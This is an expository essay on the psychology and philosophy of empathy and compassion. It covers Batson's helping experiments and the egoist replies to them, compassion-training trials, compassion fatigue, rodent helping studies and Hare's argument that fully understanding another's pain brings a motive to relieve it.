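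Batson and Shaw count more than half a dozen experiments with this design, and report that an easy exit reduced helping only among people who felt mostly distress. But Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes a 1983 experiment in which distressed participants were more likely to help than compassionate ones when they would otherwise have to watch every shock. In another experiment that year, Batson's team made helping a greater sacrifice, and participants who reported mostly compassion then behaved much like the distressed ones.

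A compassionate student might help Elaine only because she expects to go on thinking about her after leaving the room. Eric Stocks and his colleagues tested this explanation in 2009 by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget the person in need. Those who felt compassion still helped, which is hard to explain if they were only trying to avoid an unpleasant memory.

### Guilt, credit and sadness

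People might also help because they would feel guilty if they didn't. Batson's team gave participants various excuses for not helping. The cleverest was a test they had to pass before they could take the shocks in the other person's place. The experimenters told some participants that most students passed and others that most failed. Someone who only wants to avoid guilt can volunteer for the hard test and not try very hard, since nobody could blame her for failing. Participants with little compassion did worse when told the test was hard, while those with more compassion did better, as one would expect if they wanted to pass.

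Other participants expected to help someone avoid shocks, but then learned that they would not get the chance. If they had wanted credit for helping, they should have been disappointed. Instead, compassionate participants' moods improved when the other person escaped the shocks by luck, about as much as when they had helped her themselves. This is evidence against a wish for praise or pride, but they could still have wanted the pleasure of seeing someone relieved, which they would also get when she escaped by luck. Smith, Keating and Stotland proposed this as the real motive in 1989. Batson's team tested that explanation separately and rejected it.

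The social psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed that compassion makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. In experiments his team published in 1987, compassionate participants helped less if they had just received praise or money, or if they believed that a drug was temporarily keeping their mood from changing, so that helping could not improve it. Batson's team replied in 1989 with experiments in which compassionate participants helped just as much when they expected something else to improve their mood soon. In 1990, John Dovidio and his colleagues found that compassion for someone over one problem made people more willing to help with that problem but not with a different one, although either kind of help should have cheered them up.

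### Feeling at one with the sufferer

In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues argued instead that a person who takes another's perspective comes to see part of herself in the other, a feeling they called oneness. In helping the other, she is therefore partly helping herself. A friend's stubbed toe may hurt her emotionally, as an injury to someone who is part of herself, even though her own toe does not throb.

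In the first of three studies, 90 students each imagined that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a family member had just been evicted. They chose how much help they would give, on a scale that began with no help and giving the person an apartment guide, and later included hosting the person for several days. They also rated their compassion, distress, sadness and oneness with the person. Across the three studies, compassion no longer predicted willingness to help once the researchers accounted for oneness.

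This is a serious challenge, but its force depends on which feeling comes first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that helping correlates at 0.40 with compassion and 0.60 with oneness, and that the two feelings correlate at 0.65 with each other. With oneness held constant, compassion predicts almost nothing, since 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.65 is only 0.01. If oneness causes both compassion and helping, compassion does not contribute to helping. But the correlations could be the same if compassion makes people feel closer to someone and that closeness leads them to help, in which case compassion would be the original cause. The students also only said what they would do, and people may offer a brother a bed because it is expected of family.

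Batson accepts that the difference between altruism and egoism requires two separate selves. According to Cialdini and colleagues, he and Shaw doubted that selves ever truly merge, "except perhaps in some mystical states". His team ran its own tests in 1997 and found that merging did not explain why compassionate people helped. Help that came from merging would also be hard to call selfish. A woman who takes in her evicted friend because she counts the friend's troubles among her own still wants the friend to have somewhere to sleep, which is most of what people mean by "unselfish".

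Cialdini and colleagues objected more generally that Batson's team had ruled out egoistic motives one at a time. Sadness may explain the results of an experiment that rules out guilt, and vice versa. This is a fair criticism, but an egoist who relies on it needs a different motive for nearly every experiment. The experiments make it likely that compassion gives people a motive that their own relief would not satisfy, but they don't rule out every selfish explanation.

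### What instructions to empathise do

In many of these experiments, the researchers raised or lowered compassion by telling participants how to listen. Some had to imagine how the person in need felt, and others had to stay objective and detached. In *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020) asked which of the two instructions changes compassion. They collected 177 results from 85 papers, some of which included participants who received neither instruction. The table gives the difference in reported compassion between groups, in standard deviations.

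| Comparison | Results pooled | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine the other's feelings, against no instructions | 18 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.17 |
| No instructions, against remain objective | 13 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Imagine the other's feelings, against remain objective | 107 | 0.68 | 0.61 to 0.76 |

Telling people to imagine someone's feelings therefore raised their compassion little, if at all, while telling them to stay detached lowered it. The 0.68 is probably too high, since adding the first two differences gives only 0.53. McAuliffe and colleagues also found signs of selective reporting. Of the 107 results, 90 were statistically significant, although only 43 came from studies large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect. Their corrected estimates ranged from 0.05 to 0.68, depending on the method, but they think a medium-sized effect is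 likely.

In Batson's experiments, participants in the "high empathy" groups were probably responding as most people do when they hear about someone in trouble, while those in the "low empathy" groups were holding back. The experiments that told participants to stay detached therefore show what happens when people suppress their compassion. That instruction may also have reduced helping by itself, by suggesting that the experimenter didn't expect participants to get involved.

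McAuliffe and colleagues conclude that compassion is a common reaction to suffering and so probably precedes much everyday helping. But their conclusion is about people who have paid attention. The participants had come to a laboratory and had little choice about hearing the story, which they could have turned off at home.

### Sharing a feeling and caring about it

In Batson's experiments, distress included any self-focused upset, even if it didn't resemble what Elaine felt. To find out whether shared feeling leads to helping, researchers have to measure sharing and compassion separately. Zaki (2016) treats the motive to help as a third component of empathy and writes that people who share and understand others' states are "often" compelled to help, which leaves open which component leads them to help.

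Jordan, Amir and Bloom (2016), in *Are Empathy and Concern Psychologically Distinct?*, wrote a questionnaire about how readily people catch or share others' feelings, and compared it with a measure of concern for others. The two measures formed separate factors. People with more concern behaved more generously. Once the researchers allowed for concern, people who shared more feelings were no more generous, and in some analyses were less generous. Both measures rely on self-report, and people are poor judges of their own empathy. The negative results also come from comparing people with the same level of concern, whereas most people who share a lot of feelings may also care a lot.

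In *Empathic Care and Distress*, Ashar and colleagues (2017) scanned 66 people as they listened to true stories of suffering. Care, the warm feeling that goes with compassion, was more closely associated with brain regions involved in reward and value, and distress with regions involved in movement and bodily sensation. But both feelings tended to go with larger donations, so distress does not always make people less generous. The women with mirror-pain synaesthesia, who feel pain when they see it, also gave more than other women did.

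### When distress makes people help

Batson and Shaw's account of motives helps explain these mixed results. A distressed person can get relief by helping, by having someone else help, or by getting away from the sufferer, and will choose whichever is easiest. Distress should therefore make people help when they can't leave, helping is easy and likely to work, and nobody else is about to do it. Otherwise it should make them withdraw.

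The women with mirror pain could pay to make the next video easier to watch, but they could not leave. Donors who have just heard a sad story in a scanner are in a similar position, except that donating won't change the story. A nurse upset by a burned man's cries can't simply go home, as a visitor with the same feelings could. Her distress may make her gentler, or it may make her hurry, because finishing the dressing also ends her distress.

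The effect of another person's visible distress on helping also depends on what other reasons there are to help. In *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game*, Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer (2011) measured helping in a computer game in which the other player's character sometimes showed distress. In the first experiment, with 68 people, signs of distress increased helping. But they accounted for only 10% of the variation that the other effects did not explain, compared with 52% for how much the player had to give up to help and 52% for whether the other player had helped first. In the second experiment, signs of distress affected helping only when the other player had not helped first. People may respond to distress mainly when they have no stronger reason to help, though a cartoon figure's distress is much less upsetting than a real person's.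 The researchers also did not measure whether the players felt any distress themselves.

Compassion does not guarantee help either. According to Batson and Shaw, compassionate people also consider the burden of helping, and prefer to let someone else help if that is easier and works as well. If the burden is too great, they may lose their motive to help, or get rid of it by denying that the person needs help or deciding that she does not deserve it.

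### Choosing not to empathise

If feeling for others can be demanding, people may avoid it. Cameron and colleagues (2019), in *Empathy Is Hard Work*, let participants choose repeatedly between two decks of cards. With one deck, they saw a picture of a person and had to try to feel what that person felt. With the other, they only had to describe the person. Across 11 studies with 1,204 participants, people tended to avoid the first deck.

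Participants were not avoiding empathy to protect their money, because they were not asked to pay anything or help anyone. They found empathising more effortful and unpleasant than describing, and felt less good at it. When the researchers led them to believe that they were good at empathising, the avoidance disappeared. This suggests that the effort, and perhaps the fear of doing it badly, put them off at least as much as the other person's misery did.

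This may not contradict the finding that people feel compassion without being told to, because Cameron and colleagues asked people to share a feeling deliberately, whereas McAuliffe and colleagues measured compassion after people had heard someone's story. Automatic compassion could also explain both findings. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that people who expect to feel compassion automatically, and to spend time or money as a result, have a good reason not to look. They also mention that people may instead routinely make an effort to see things from a sufferer's point of view, which better fits the evidence that being busy with another mental task reduces some parts of empathy.

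### Whether empathy is a good guide

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that people should not rely on shared feeling to decide whom to help. He compares it to a spotlight that lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. People feel it most readily for those who are attractive, nearby or like themselves, and nobody can feel the pain of a thousand people a thousand times as strongly as the pain of one. Bloom cites an experiment in which people offered about as much money for a drug to save one child as for a drug to save eight, and offered much more when they saw the single child's name and picture. He recommends compassion guided by reasoning about who needs help and what will work.

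Some of the best evidence for his case comes from a 1995 experiment by Batson. People heard an interview with Sheri, a gravely ill girl on a waiting list for treatment, and could move her ahead of children who had been waiting longer or needed it more. About three-quarters of those who imagined her feelings moved her up, compared with about a third of those who stayed objective. McAuliffe and colleagues mention a similar effect on mock jurors, who felt more sympathy for badly injured plaintiffs and were more likely to find the defendant liable, even though the evidence about liability was the same.

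These results support Bloom's point about partiality but raise a problem for his remedy. The instruction to imagine Sheri's feelings is the kind that Batson's team used to vary compassion, and the jurors reported sympathy. Compassion for one person can be as unfair to others as sharing that person's pain. The reasoning that Bloom wants to add to compassion would have protected the other children, but someone who shares another's pain could apply the same reasoning.

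Zaki replies that empathy is less fixed than Bloom suggests. He argues that people approach or avoid empathy depending on what they expect from it, so its usual biases partly reflect choices and can change. In experiments he published with Karina Schumann and Carol Dweck in 2014, people who believed empathy can be developed tried harder to empathize when it was difficult, such as when they disagreed with someone about a political issue that mattered to them. People can also choose to empathize with a stranger, or to hear from someone on the other side of a conflict.

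The meta-analysis gives only limited support to Zaki's reply that empathy is a choice. If it is, one might expect people to feel more compassion when a researcher asks them to empathise, but they barely did. McAuliffe and colleagues note that participants had little incentive to try, and that a few written sentences may be too weak to change much. They also found no consistent evidence that the instructions worked differently for people outside the participants' own group. Zaki's reply seems to address empathy's partiality better than its insensitivity to numbers. A woman may learn to feel for a refugee as she does for her neighbour, but she still has to count to know that a thousand refugees need more help than one.

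### Rats and voles

Rats also help each other, and researchers disagree about why. In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put each free rat in an arena with a cagemate trapped in a narrow tube. Over several days, most of the free rats learned to open the tube's door, but rats seldom opened it when the tube was empty or held a toy rat. When a second tube contained chocolate, the free rats typically opened both tubes and left some chocolate for the other rat.

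A rat might open the door because the trapped animal's distress upsets it, because it cares about the other rat, or because it wants company. The team tried to rule out the last motive by releasing the trapped rat into a separate area, and the free rats kept opening the door. But those rats had already learned to open it when it let the two rats play together. Alan Silberberg and his colleagues reported in 2014 that rats without this earlier experience rarely learned to release the other rat into a separate area, and concluded that rats may open the door for company rather than to rescue the other rat.

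Company does not fully explain why rats free each other. In a later experiment, Bartal's team gave free rats midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety. The drugged rats were less likely to release a trapped rat but still opened a tube of chocolate, so they were not just too drowsy or clumsy to help. This suggests that a rat needs to be somewhat upset to help. It does not show whether the rat wants to end the other's distress or its own. Batson's team tried to separate these motives in people by giving them an easy way to leave. The free rats had room to keep their distance, but perhaps not enough to get away from the trapped rat's smell and calls.

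Prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs, console each other. James Burkett and his colleagues reported in 2016 that a vole groomed its partner more after the partner had been through a stressful experience out of its sight. The observer's stress hormones rose to match the partner's, which looks like shared feeling. Yet the observer still approached its partner, and it did not respond to stressed strangers in the same way. When the researchers blocked receptors for the hormone oxytocin in the anterior cingulate, the extra grooming stopped. Grooming may also calm the vole that does it, so the observer could be reducing its own distress, though it could presumably have done that by moving away from its partner.

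## Trials that train compassion instead of distress

Batson's experiments suggest that distress often makes people leave and compassion makes them help, so turning distress into compassion could be useful. Tania Singer and Olga Klimecki proposed a model of how the two states arise, and Singer describes its current form in her 2025 review. A person who witnesses suffering usually starts by sharing some of it. This feels bad but does no harm unless it turns into empathic distress, which makes her want to get away and may burn her out over time. She may instead respond with compassion, which makes her want to approach and help. In the model, compassion depends on a separate, evolutionarily old system for care and affiliation.

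The distinction came partly from experiments with Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk and former molecular biologist. He watched a documentary about neglected children in an orphanage and thought about them the next day in a brain scanner. When he generated compassion, the scans showed activity in regions that respond to rewards and pleasant feelings, but not the response that another's pain usually produces in the anterior insula and cingulate. When he tried only to share the children's suffering, that response appeared and he reported a great deal of distress, which he could get rid of only by returning to compassion.

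### What the trainings ask people to do

Most compassion training adapts Buddhist meditation. Leiberg and colleagues had women spend six hours in silence, sitting or walking. Each woman imagined herself, then someone she loved, someone she felt neutral about, someone she found difficult, and finally all human beings, while repeating wishes such as "May you be happy". The exercise doesn't require anyone to be suffering, so it trains general goodwill as much as a response to pain.

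Other programmes focus more on suffering. In *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior*, Weng, Fox and colleagues (2015) had people follow recorded instructions for 30 minutes a day over two weeks. Participants imagined a time when each person they thought about had suffered, noticed what they felt in their own bodies, and wished that person free of suffering. In *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021) used a four-week phone programme that ended with *tong-len*. In this practice, the meditator imagines breathing in another's suffering as hot, smoky air and breathing out relief as cool, clean air. This sounds rather like sharing the suffering, at least at first, so "compassion training" does not always teach people to stop sharing it.

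### Empathy training followed by compassion training

Klimecki's team tested the model in *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2013). Twenty-five women took a one-day, six-hour course in empathy, which trained them to share other people's feelings, and later a course of the same length in compassion. Another 28 took two courses in memory techniques. The researchers scanned the women's brains while they watched videos of people suffering. After the empathy course, the first group felt worse during the videos, and their anterior insula and cingulate responded more. Memory training had neither effect.

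The compassion course reversed the increase in negative feeling and raised positive feeling. Klimecki's team also found more activity in the ventral striatum, the medial orbitofrontal cortex and a front part of the cingulate, none of which overlapped with the regions the empathy course had affected. According to Singer, though, negative feeling only returned to its level before any training. The women apparently still felt about as bad as untrained viewers do, but they also felt some warmth. On this evidence, compassion may add to shared feeling rather than replace it.

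All the women who took both courses took the empathy course first, so some of their improvement may have come from giving up an exercise that made them miserable. The study had no comparison group that stopped after the empathy course. The women also knew what each course was meant to make them feel. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* notes that the researchers did not assign them to groups at random, and that women who practised more at home did not show larger changes. With only 25 women, however, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of practice. The study measured feelings and brain activity, not whether the women who felt more distress would have walked away from someone in need.

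### Whether trained people help more

Leiberg and colleagues measured helping in 27 women who took the compassion course and 32 who took a memory course. In their computer game, each player steered a character through a maze towards a treasure worth half a Swiss franc, and could use her own keys to free a stranger stuck behind a gate. The strangers were actually part of the program. Two to five days after the course, the compassion group helped more than before, while the memory group's helping did not change reliably.

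The increase in the compassion group was significant only on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.04), which counts only changes in the predicted direction. On the usual two-sided test, *p* would be about 0.08. The evidence that the two groups changed differently was a little stronger (*p* = 0.05). But the women joined whichever group suited their schedules, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The training had no detectable effect on the dictator game, in which a player divides points between herself and someone else. Leiberg and colleagues suggest that people divide money according to a norm of fairness, which compassion training does not change. In support of this, women who had practised more helped more in rounds where the other player had not helped them first, though this result comes from 19 women and another one-sided test. It may simply be that one day of training has little or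 no effect on behaviour.

Weng and colleagues randomly assigned people to train in either compassion or reappraisal, which meant practising less upsetting ways to think about stressful events in their own lives. Afterwards, each participant saw a player with $10 give just $1 to another player. The participant could spend up to $5 of her own money to help the second player, who received double what she spent. The 13 people trained in compassion spent $1.14 on average, and the 17 trained in reappraisal spent $0.61.

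Compassion training did not necessarily cause this difference. The researchers also compared both groups with 89 untrained people from an earlier study. The compassion group did not give reliably more than the untrained people (*p* = 0.36), but the reappraisal group gave less. Perhaps people who practise talking themselves out of being upset also become less upset about a stranger's bad luck. The untrained people are an imperfect comparison because they had played against live opponents and taken every role in the game. Still, Weng and colleagues concede that reappraisal training may have reduced helping without compassion training increasing it.

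### Comparing compassion training with a placebo

People who have spent weeks learning compassion know what the researchers hope to see. A memory course does not control for this, because nobody expects it to make them kinder. Leiberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem by presenting their game as a treasure hunt, but the purpose of most compassion measures is more obvious.

Ashar and colleagues therefore gave one group a placebo. They randomly assigned 57 people to three groups, all of which heard a true story about a suffering person each day for four weeks. Twenty-one meditated on the person. Eighteen used a salt-water nasal spray that they believed contained oxytocin, a hormone the researchers said enhances compassion. The other 18 just listened. Before and after the four weeks, everyone heard 24 such stories and could donate up to $100 of their earnings in response to each. They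 also rated feelings and judgements related to compassion, such as tenderness and how much the person was to blame.

The table shows how much more the meditators' responses changed than each other group's did. The last column is in standard deviations, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Meditation compared with | Donations | Feelings and judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Listening only | +$8.17 ($2.22 to $14.11) | +1.17 (0.69 to 1.76) |
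| Fake oxytocin | +$5.95 (−$2.33 to $14.23) | +0.69 (0.10 to 1.34) |

The meditators did not donate reliably more than they had at the start. They ended up giving more than the listeners mainly because the listeners' donations fell over the weeks. Training may therefore have kept people from growing indifferent to the stories, which would be valuable to a nurse who sees burns every day, without making them more generous.

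The comparison with the placebo weakens the claim about donations but does not refute it, because the confidence interval includes both no benefit and a benefit of $14. The claim about feelings still holds, so expectation probably does not explain the whole effect. But the meditators practised for about 20 minutes a day, while the spray users spent about two, and people who put in more effort may be keener to report that it worked. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex also increased more in the meditators than in the listeners, but the difference from the placebo group appeared only at a lenient statistical threshold. Ashar and colleagues estimate that a trial would need about 45 people per group to detect an effect of that size reliably.

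### Larger and longer trials

Singer's ReSource project involved 332 people and trained its volunteers for nine months. One three-month module trained attention, another trained care and compassion, and a third trained people to take others' perspectives. Compassion increased most after the care module, and the ability to work out what others think increased most after the perspective module. This is evidence that caring about people and understanding their thoughts can improve separately. Singer also reports that only the care module increased altruistic behaviour.

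A shorter programme had less effect on performance. In *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*, Silveira, Godara and Singer (2023) studied 218 people who used an app for ten weeks. Some meditated alone. Others took turns each day telling a partner about a difficult moment and one they felt grateful for, while the partner listened in silence. Both groups described themselves as more compassionate afterwards, but neither showed a significant increase in compassion on a computer task. Their ability to work out what others were thinking did not change.

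*Longitudinal effects of compassion training on emotion regulation and prosocial moral development* (Sun, 2026) largely avoids the problem of small samples. The trial compared eight weeks of compassion training with equally intensive relaxation training in 876 adolescents from 34 school classes. A year later, the compassion group had improved by 0.28 standard deviations more than the relaxation group on a measure of prosocial moral development, although some of the initial gain had faded.

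Pooled results are also mixed. In *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018) combined randomised trials in healthy adults and found that meditation increased compassion and empathy but did not affect aggression, prejudice or how connected people felt to others. The results also depended on the quality of the studies. In *Epidemiology of compassion*, Addiss, Richards and colleagues (2022) reviewed 82 studies of what makes people compassionate, including ten randomised trials that they took as evidence that training works. Of the 82 studies, 87% used self-report and only 24% included a behavioural measure. People who have spent weeks hearing that compassion is good may rate themselves as more compassionate even if they don't treat anyone differently.

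The volunteers were also unusual. Leiberg and colleagues advertised for people interested in mental training. Ashar and colleagues required at least a moderate interest in meditation and turned away anyone unwilling to donate to charity. We therefore can't learn much from these trials about whether training would work on people who don't already care about others, such as torturers.

### Compassion without sharing first

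Singer writes that people usually feel empathy before compassion, but that experts such as Ricard can go straight to compassion. If so, a person can want someone's suffering to end without sharing it.

Ricard's scans are weak evidence for this. He is one man with very unusual training, and he had watched the documentary the day before. He may have shared the children's suffering then and drawn on the memory in the scanner. A weak response in the insula and cingulate also does not prove that he felt nothing unpleasant.

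Other studies have not found such a clean separation. In *Regulation of the Neural Circuitry of Emotion by Compassion Meditation*, Lutz, Brefczynski-Lewis and colleagues (2008) played emotional sounds to novice and expert meditators. The sounds widened the meditators' pupils and activated limbic regions, which are involved in emotion. A meta-analysis of 16 imaging studies of compassion, described in *Compassion As an Intervention to Attune to Universal Suffering*, found consistent activity in the anterior insula and part of the cingulate, which Singer assigns to empathy, but not in the orbitofrontal cortex, which she assigns to compassion. Few of the 16 studies used loving-kindness meditation, which may explain the difference. In Ashar and colleagues' trial, brain patterns linked to care and to distress both tended to increase with training, though not significantly.

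Compassion may change how people handle the pain they share. According to *Visual Attention to Suffering After Compassion Training*, people who looked longer at pictures of suffering after compassion training tended to have weaker responses in an area covering parts of the anterior insula and orbitofrontal cortex. After reappraisal training, people who looked longer tended to have stronger responses there. These are only correlations, but they suggest that some people learned to keep looking without becoming more upset.

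Everyday cases are better evidence that people can feel compassion without sharing the other person's pain. A man who hears that a colleague is passing a kidney stone can hope it is over soon, and call to ask if she needs anything, without feeling any pain himself. He does have to know that she is in pain and care about her.

### Burnout in carers

*Breaking the taboo* dates the term "compassion fatigue" to 1992, when Carla Joinson used it in an article about exhausted nurses. Singer considers it a misnomer. Since compassion made people in her studies feel better while they watched suffering, she thinks carers wear themselves out by taking on patients' distress, and she proposes "empathic distress fatigue" instead. Charles Figley, who made the older term well known, would partly agree. *Kindergarten teachers’ compassion fatigue* explains that in his model, each empathic response uses up some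 of a carer's energy until she has little empathy left.

Singer's proposal covers only part of compassion fatigue, which *The development of the Compassion Satisfaction and Compassion Fatigue scale* divides into secondary traumatic stress and burnout. Secondary traumatic stress involves fear, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts after exposure to traumatic events. *A Systematic Review of Job Demands and Resources Associated with Compassion Fatigue* names excessive empathic engagement with traumatic information as a risk factor for it, which fits Singer's proposal. Burnout involves hopelessness and difficulty coping with work, and has more to do with workplace stress. A nurse who shares nobody's pain could still burn out from night shifts. *The Prevalence of Compassion Fatigue and Burnout among Healthcare Professionals* reports that researchers have used "compassion fatigue" interchangeably with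 "secondary traumatic stress" and "vicarious trauma", so it can be hard to tell which condition a study measured.

Compassion itself may also be tiring. A nurse who wants to relieve a patient's pain but can't get a doctor to prescribe more painkillers may be frustrated several times a shift. The women in Klimecki's study watched videos of strangers they had no responsibility for, so their good mood is weak evidence of how that nurse will feel after ten years.

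To test Singer's proposal, researchers would need to follow carers over several years and measure distress, compassion and workload separately. They would also have to find out whether distress or exhaustion comes first, because exhaustion could make a nurse more easily distressed. Ashar and colleagues cite evidence that compassion training reduces burnout in medical staff, but the training might help partly by giving them quiet time away from patients.

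## Arguments that full understanding includes wanting the pain to stop

Some philosophers think that someone who is unmoved by another's pain has failed to represent it fully, so her indifference is a defect in her knowledge. If they are right, anyone who fully understood a pain would have a motive to relieve it, whatever else she wanted. This view conflicts with compassion training, which assumes that a person can understand suffering and still need to learn to care about it.

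Philosophers who hold that full understanding includes wanting the pain to stop must explain what a well-informed torturer is missing, without simply defining full understanding to include concern. R. M. Hare's answer was that people cannot fully know another's suffering without acquiring a preference about it. Colin Marshall's answer is that compassion puts people in contact with others' pain much as sight puts them in contact with colours.

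### Hare's argument

Suppose a woman wants to practise the drums while the man downstairs has a migraine, which the noise makes worse. Applied to her, the argument of Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) runs as follows:

1. To know the man's suffering fully, she must represent how it is for him, including how strongly he wants the noise to stop.
2. If she fully knows what she would want in his place, with his body, character and desires, she now wants the same thing equally strongly for that imagined case.
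3. If she judges that she ought to drum, she prescribes drumming for every situation with the same general features, including the imagined one in which she has the migraine.
4. Her wish to drum now conflicts with another wish of her own, and she must weigh the two as she would weigh any of her conflicting wishes.
5. She can therefore judge that she ought to drum only if her wish to drum is the stronger.

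Only the first two steps concern understanding. The third is a further moral premise, although Hare thought it followed from the meaning of "ought". The fourth concerns rational choice.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard named the second step the principle of conditional reflection. In a passage quoted in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* (Rabinowicz, 2009), Hare says that he cannot "know the extent and quality of others' suffering" without having equal motivations about what should happen to him in their place. Hare also endorsed Gibbard's reading of the argument, remarking that Gibbard, unlike many writers, "gets me right" (quoted in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, Daskal, 2019).

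The first step assumes that suffering includes wanting the suffering to stop. This is reasonable for a migraine, but a man on morphine may say that he is in pain but doesn't mind it. Someone could understand his pain perfectly without sharing a wish for it to stop, because he has no such wish.

### Knowing an aversion without acquiring it

Rabinowicz doubts the second step because people do not always endorse the desires they would have in another situation. He knows that he would want to cause pain if he were a sadist, but this does not make him want, now, to cause pain in that case. People can also reject desires they once had. A man of forty may remember exactly how badly he wanted a neck tattoo at fifteen without at all wishing he had got one.

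Hare defended this by arguing that the word "I" is partly prescriptive. By calling someone "I", a person expresses more concern for that individual's preferences than for other people's. So if the drummer imagines having the migraine herself but does not want the noise to stop in that case, she has not really thought of the sufferer as herself.

This reply protects the principle, but it implies that she fails only to identify with the man. She could still know everything about his migraine while thinking of him as "the man downstairs". The reply also does not address the tattoo example, since the man of forty has no doubt that the boy was him.

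Rabinowicz suggests treating conditional reflection as a requirement of rationality instead of a truth about the word "I". The philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed that someone who violates a similar principle for beliefs will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose her money. But this argument works only if she thinks the imagined situation has some chance of happening. The drummer may well get a migraine one day, but the probability that she will occupy exactly her neighbour's position is zero, so nobody can use such bets to show that she is irrational if she is unmoved by his aversion.

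Daskal defends a narrower argument. Hare applied conditional reflection equally to preferences and prescriptions because he thought prescriptions express preferences. Daskal is unsure about preferences, but he thinks people can ask whether what they would prescribe in another's place rests on a sound view of what matters. They need to reflect only the prescriptions that pass this test, and the sadist's presumably would not. If the man downstairs has learned to think his own comfort is unimportant, the drummer may have to give his migraine more weight than the man himself does.

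Daskal's argument is more plausible than Hare's, but it relies less on understanding. The drummer needs some view of what matters before she can decide which of the man's prescriptions to reflect. Daskal also uses "prescribe" in a sense weak enough to be accepted by philosophers who think people can make moral judgements without being moved by them. His argument therefore limits what she can consistently judge, and he thinks it could form part of a larger case for utilitarianism, but it does not guarantee that she will want to stop drumming.

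Pain is still the best example for Hare's view. Few people would reject their aversion to a migraine as they might reject a taste for cruelty, so most people who vividly imagine having a migraine probably want it to stop in the imagined case.

### From the imagined case to the real one

Even then, the drummer's new preference is about an imagined case in which she has the migraine and wants the noise to stop. In the real case she prefers to keep drumming, and she can do so without frustrating the new preference. The two preferences therefore don't conflict in the way that wanting to practise and wanting to go to bed early do, since those wishes concern the same evening. Rabinowicz, following earlier critics, calls this the No-Conflict Problem.

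Hare could answer that the third step connects the two cases, since a moral judgement must prescribe the same thing for both. On Rabinowicz's reading, the drummer tries to extend her preference about the real case to the imagined one and sees whether it prevails there. If her wish to drum has a strength of 4 and the man's aversion a strength of 3, her wish is stronger, so she can prescribe drumming for both cases. If his aversion had a strength of 5, she would have to prescribe silence for both. Preference utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together, requires the same choices.

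The method fails when a third person is involved. Suppose that another neighbour also has a headache and an aversion of strength 2 to the drumming. (Rabinowicz uses the same numbers for a professor who would rather cycle than drive to a meeting with two waiting students.) The utilitarian total for drumming is now 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so the drummer should stop. But she imagines being each neighbour separately, so she compares her wish of strength 4 with each aversion alone, never with their sum. Her wish is stronger each time, so she still prefers to drum.

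The philosopher Ingmar Persson proposed that the drummer pretend not to know which of the three people she is. If she treats the three positions as equally likely, the expected value of drumming is (4 − 3 − 2)/3, or about −0.33, and she should stop. Persson saw that this fits poorly with Hare's project, because a rational person uses all the relevant information she has, and the drummer knows who she is. Rabinowicz adds that nobody really accepts a conclusion drawn from premises they only pretend to accept. The pretence also makes her impartial by hiding the fact that would let her favour herself, which has nothing to do with how well she understands migraines.

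Another solution comes from Zeno Vendler, who denied that imagining being someone else means imagining a different possible situation. On this view, the drummer imagines the actual evening from the man's position, so her preferences concern the same situation and do conflict. Rabinowicz thinks that this removes the gap but creates a potentially more serious difficulty. One difficulty is that the second step would now have to be that knowing the man's aversion gives her an equal aversion to the actual noise, which is close to the conclusion the argument was meant to establish.

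Hare did not accept Vendler's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he maintained that a world in which he was Napoleon would be a different world from this one, though not in its universal properties. The entry suggests it would have been more sensible to talk of imagining what it was like to be Napoleon. Imagining this may be enough to give someone mixed feelings about Waterloo, but these fall far short of a preference as strong as Napoleon's.

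### People who make no moral judgements

The third step applies only to someone who makes a moral judgement. Hare's earlier book *Freedom and Reason* (1963) illustrates this limit with an example. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. If B says that he ought to imprison A, he commits himself to saying that C ought to imprison him, which he will probably not accept. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if B merely decides to imprison A, there may be no argument to offer him.

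The drummer could likewise say that she is going to practise without using the word "ought". Munzer (1984), in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, reports that Hare admitted his theory cannot rule out universal amoralism, the position of someone who makes no moral judgements at all. Hare did think that there are self-interested reasons for teaching people a wide range of moral principles, but a person could appreciate those reasons without understanding anyone's pain.

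Munzer also doubts that people can separate their intuitions about moral words from their intuitions about what is right. He concludes that Hare's utilitarianism rests on a substantive moral intuition. If so, even someone who uses the word "ought" can reject the third step without contradicting themselves.

Hare imagined archangels, beings with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and argued that they would never disagree in their moral judgements. Their concern for everyone comes from more than their understanding, because Hare also stipulated that they have no moral weaknesses, such as partiality to themselves. Sobel, in *‘Objective Prescriptions’, A Possible ‘Patch’ for Universal Prescriptivism*, points out that nothing in the idea of an archangel requires it to make any moral judgements. The agreement therefore holds only among archangels that make them.

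### Compassion as perception

The idea that indifference is a failure to see how things are is much older than Hare. Marshall (2017), in *Schopenhauer and Non-Cognitivist Moral Realism*, attributes a version of it to the nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who thought that compassion comes from the insight that beings are not really distinct. If that were true, an egoist would simply be wrong about whose pain it is. Most people will find it harder to believe that beings are not distinct than that indifference is a failure of understanding.

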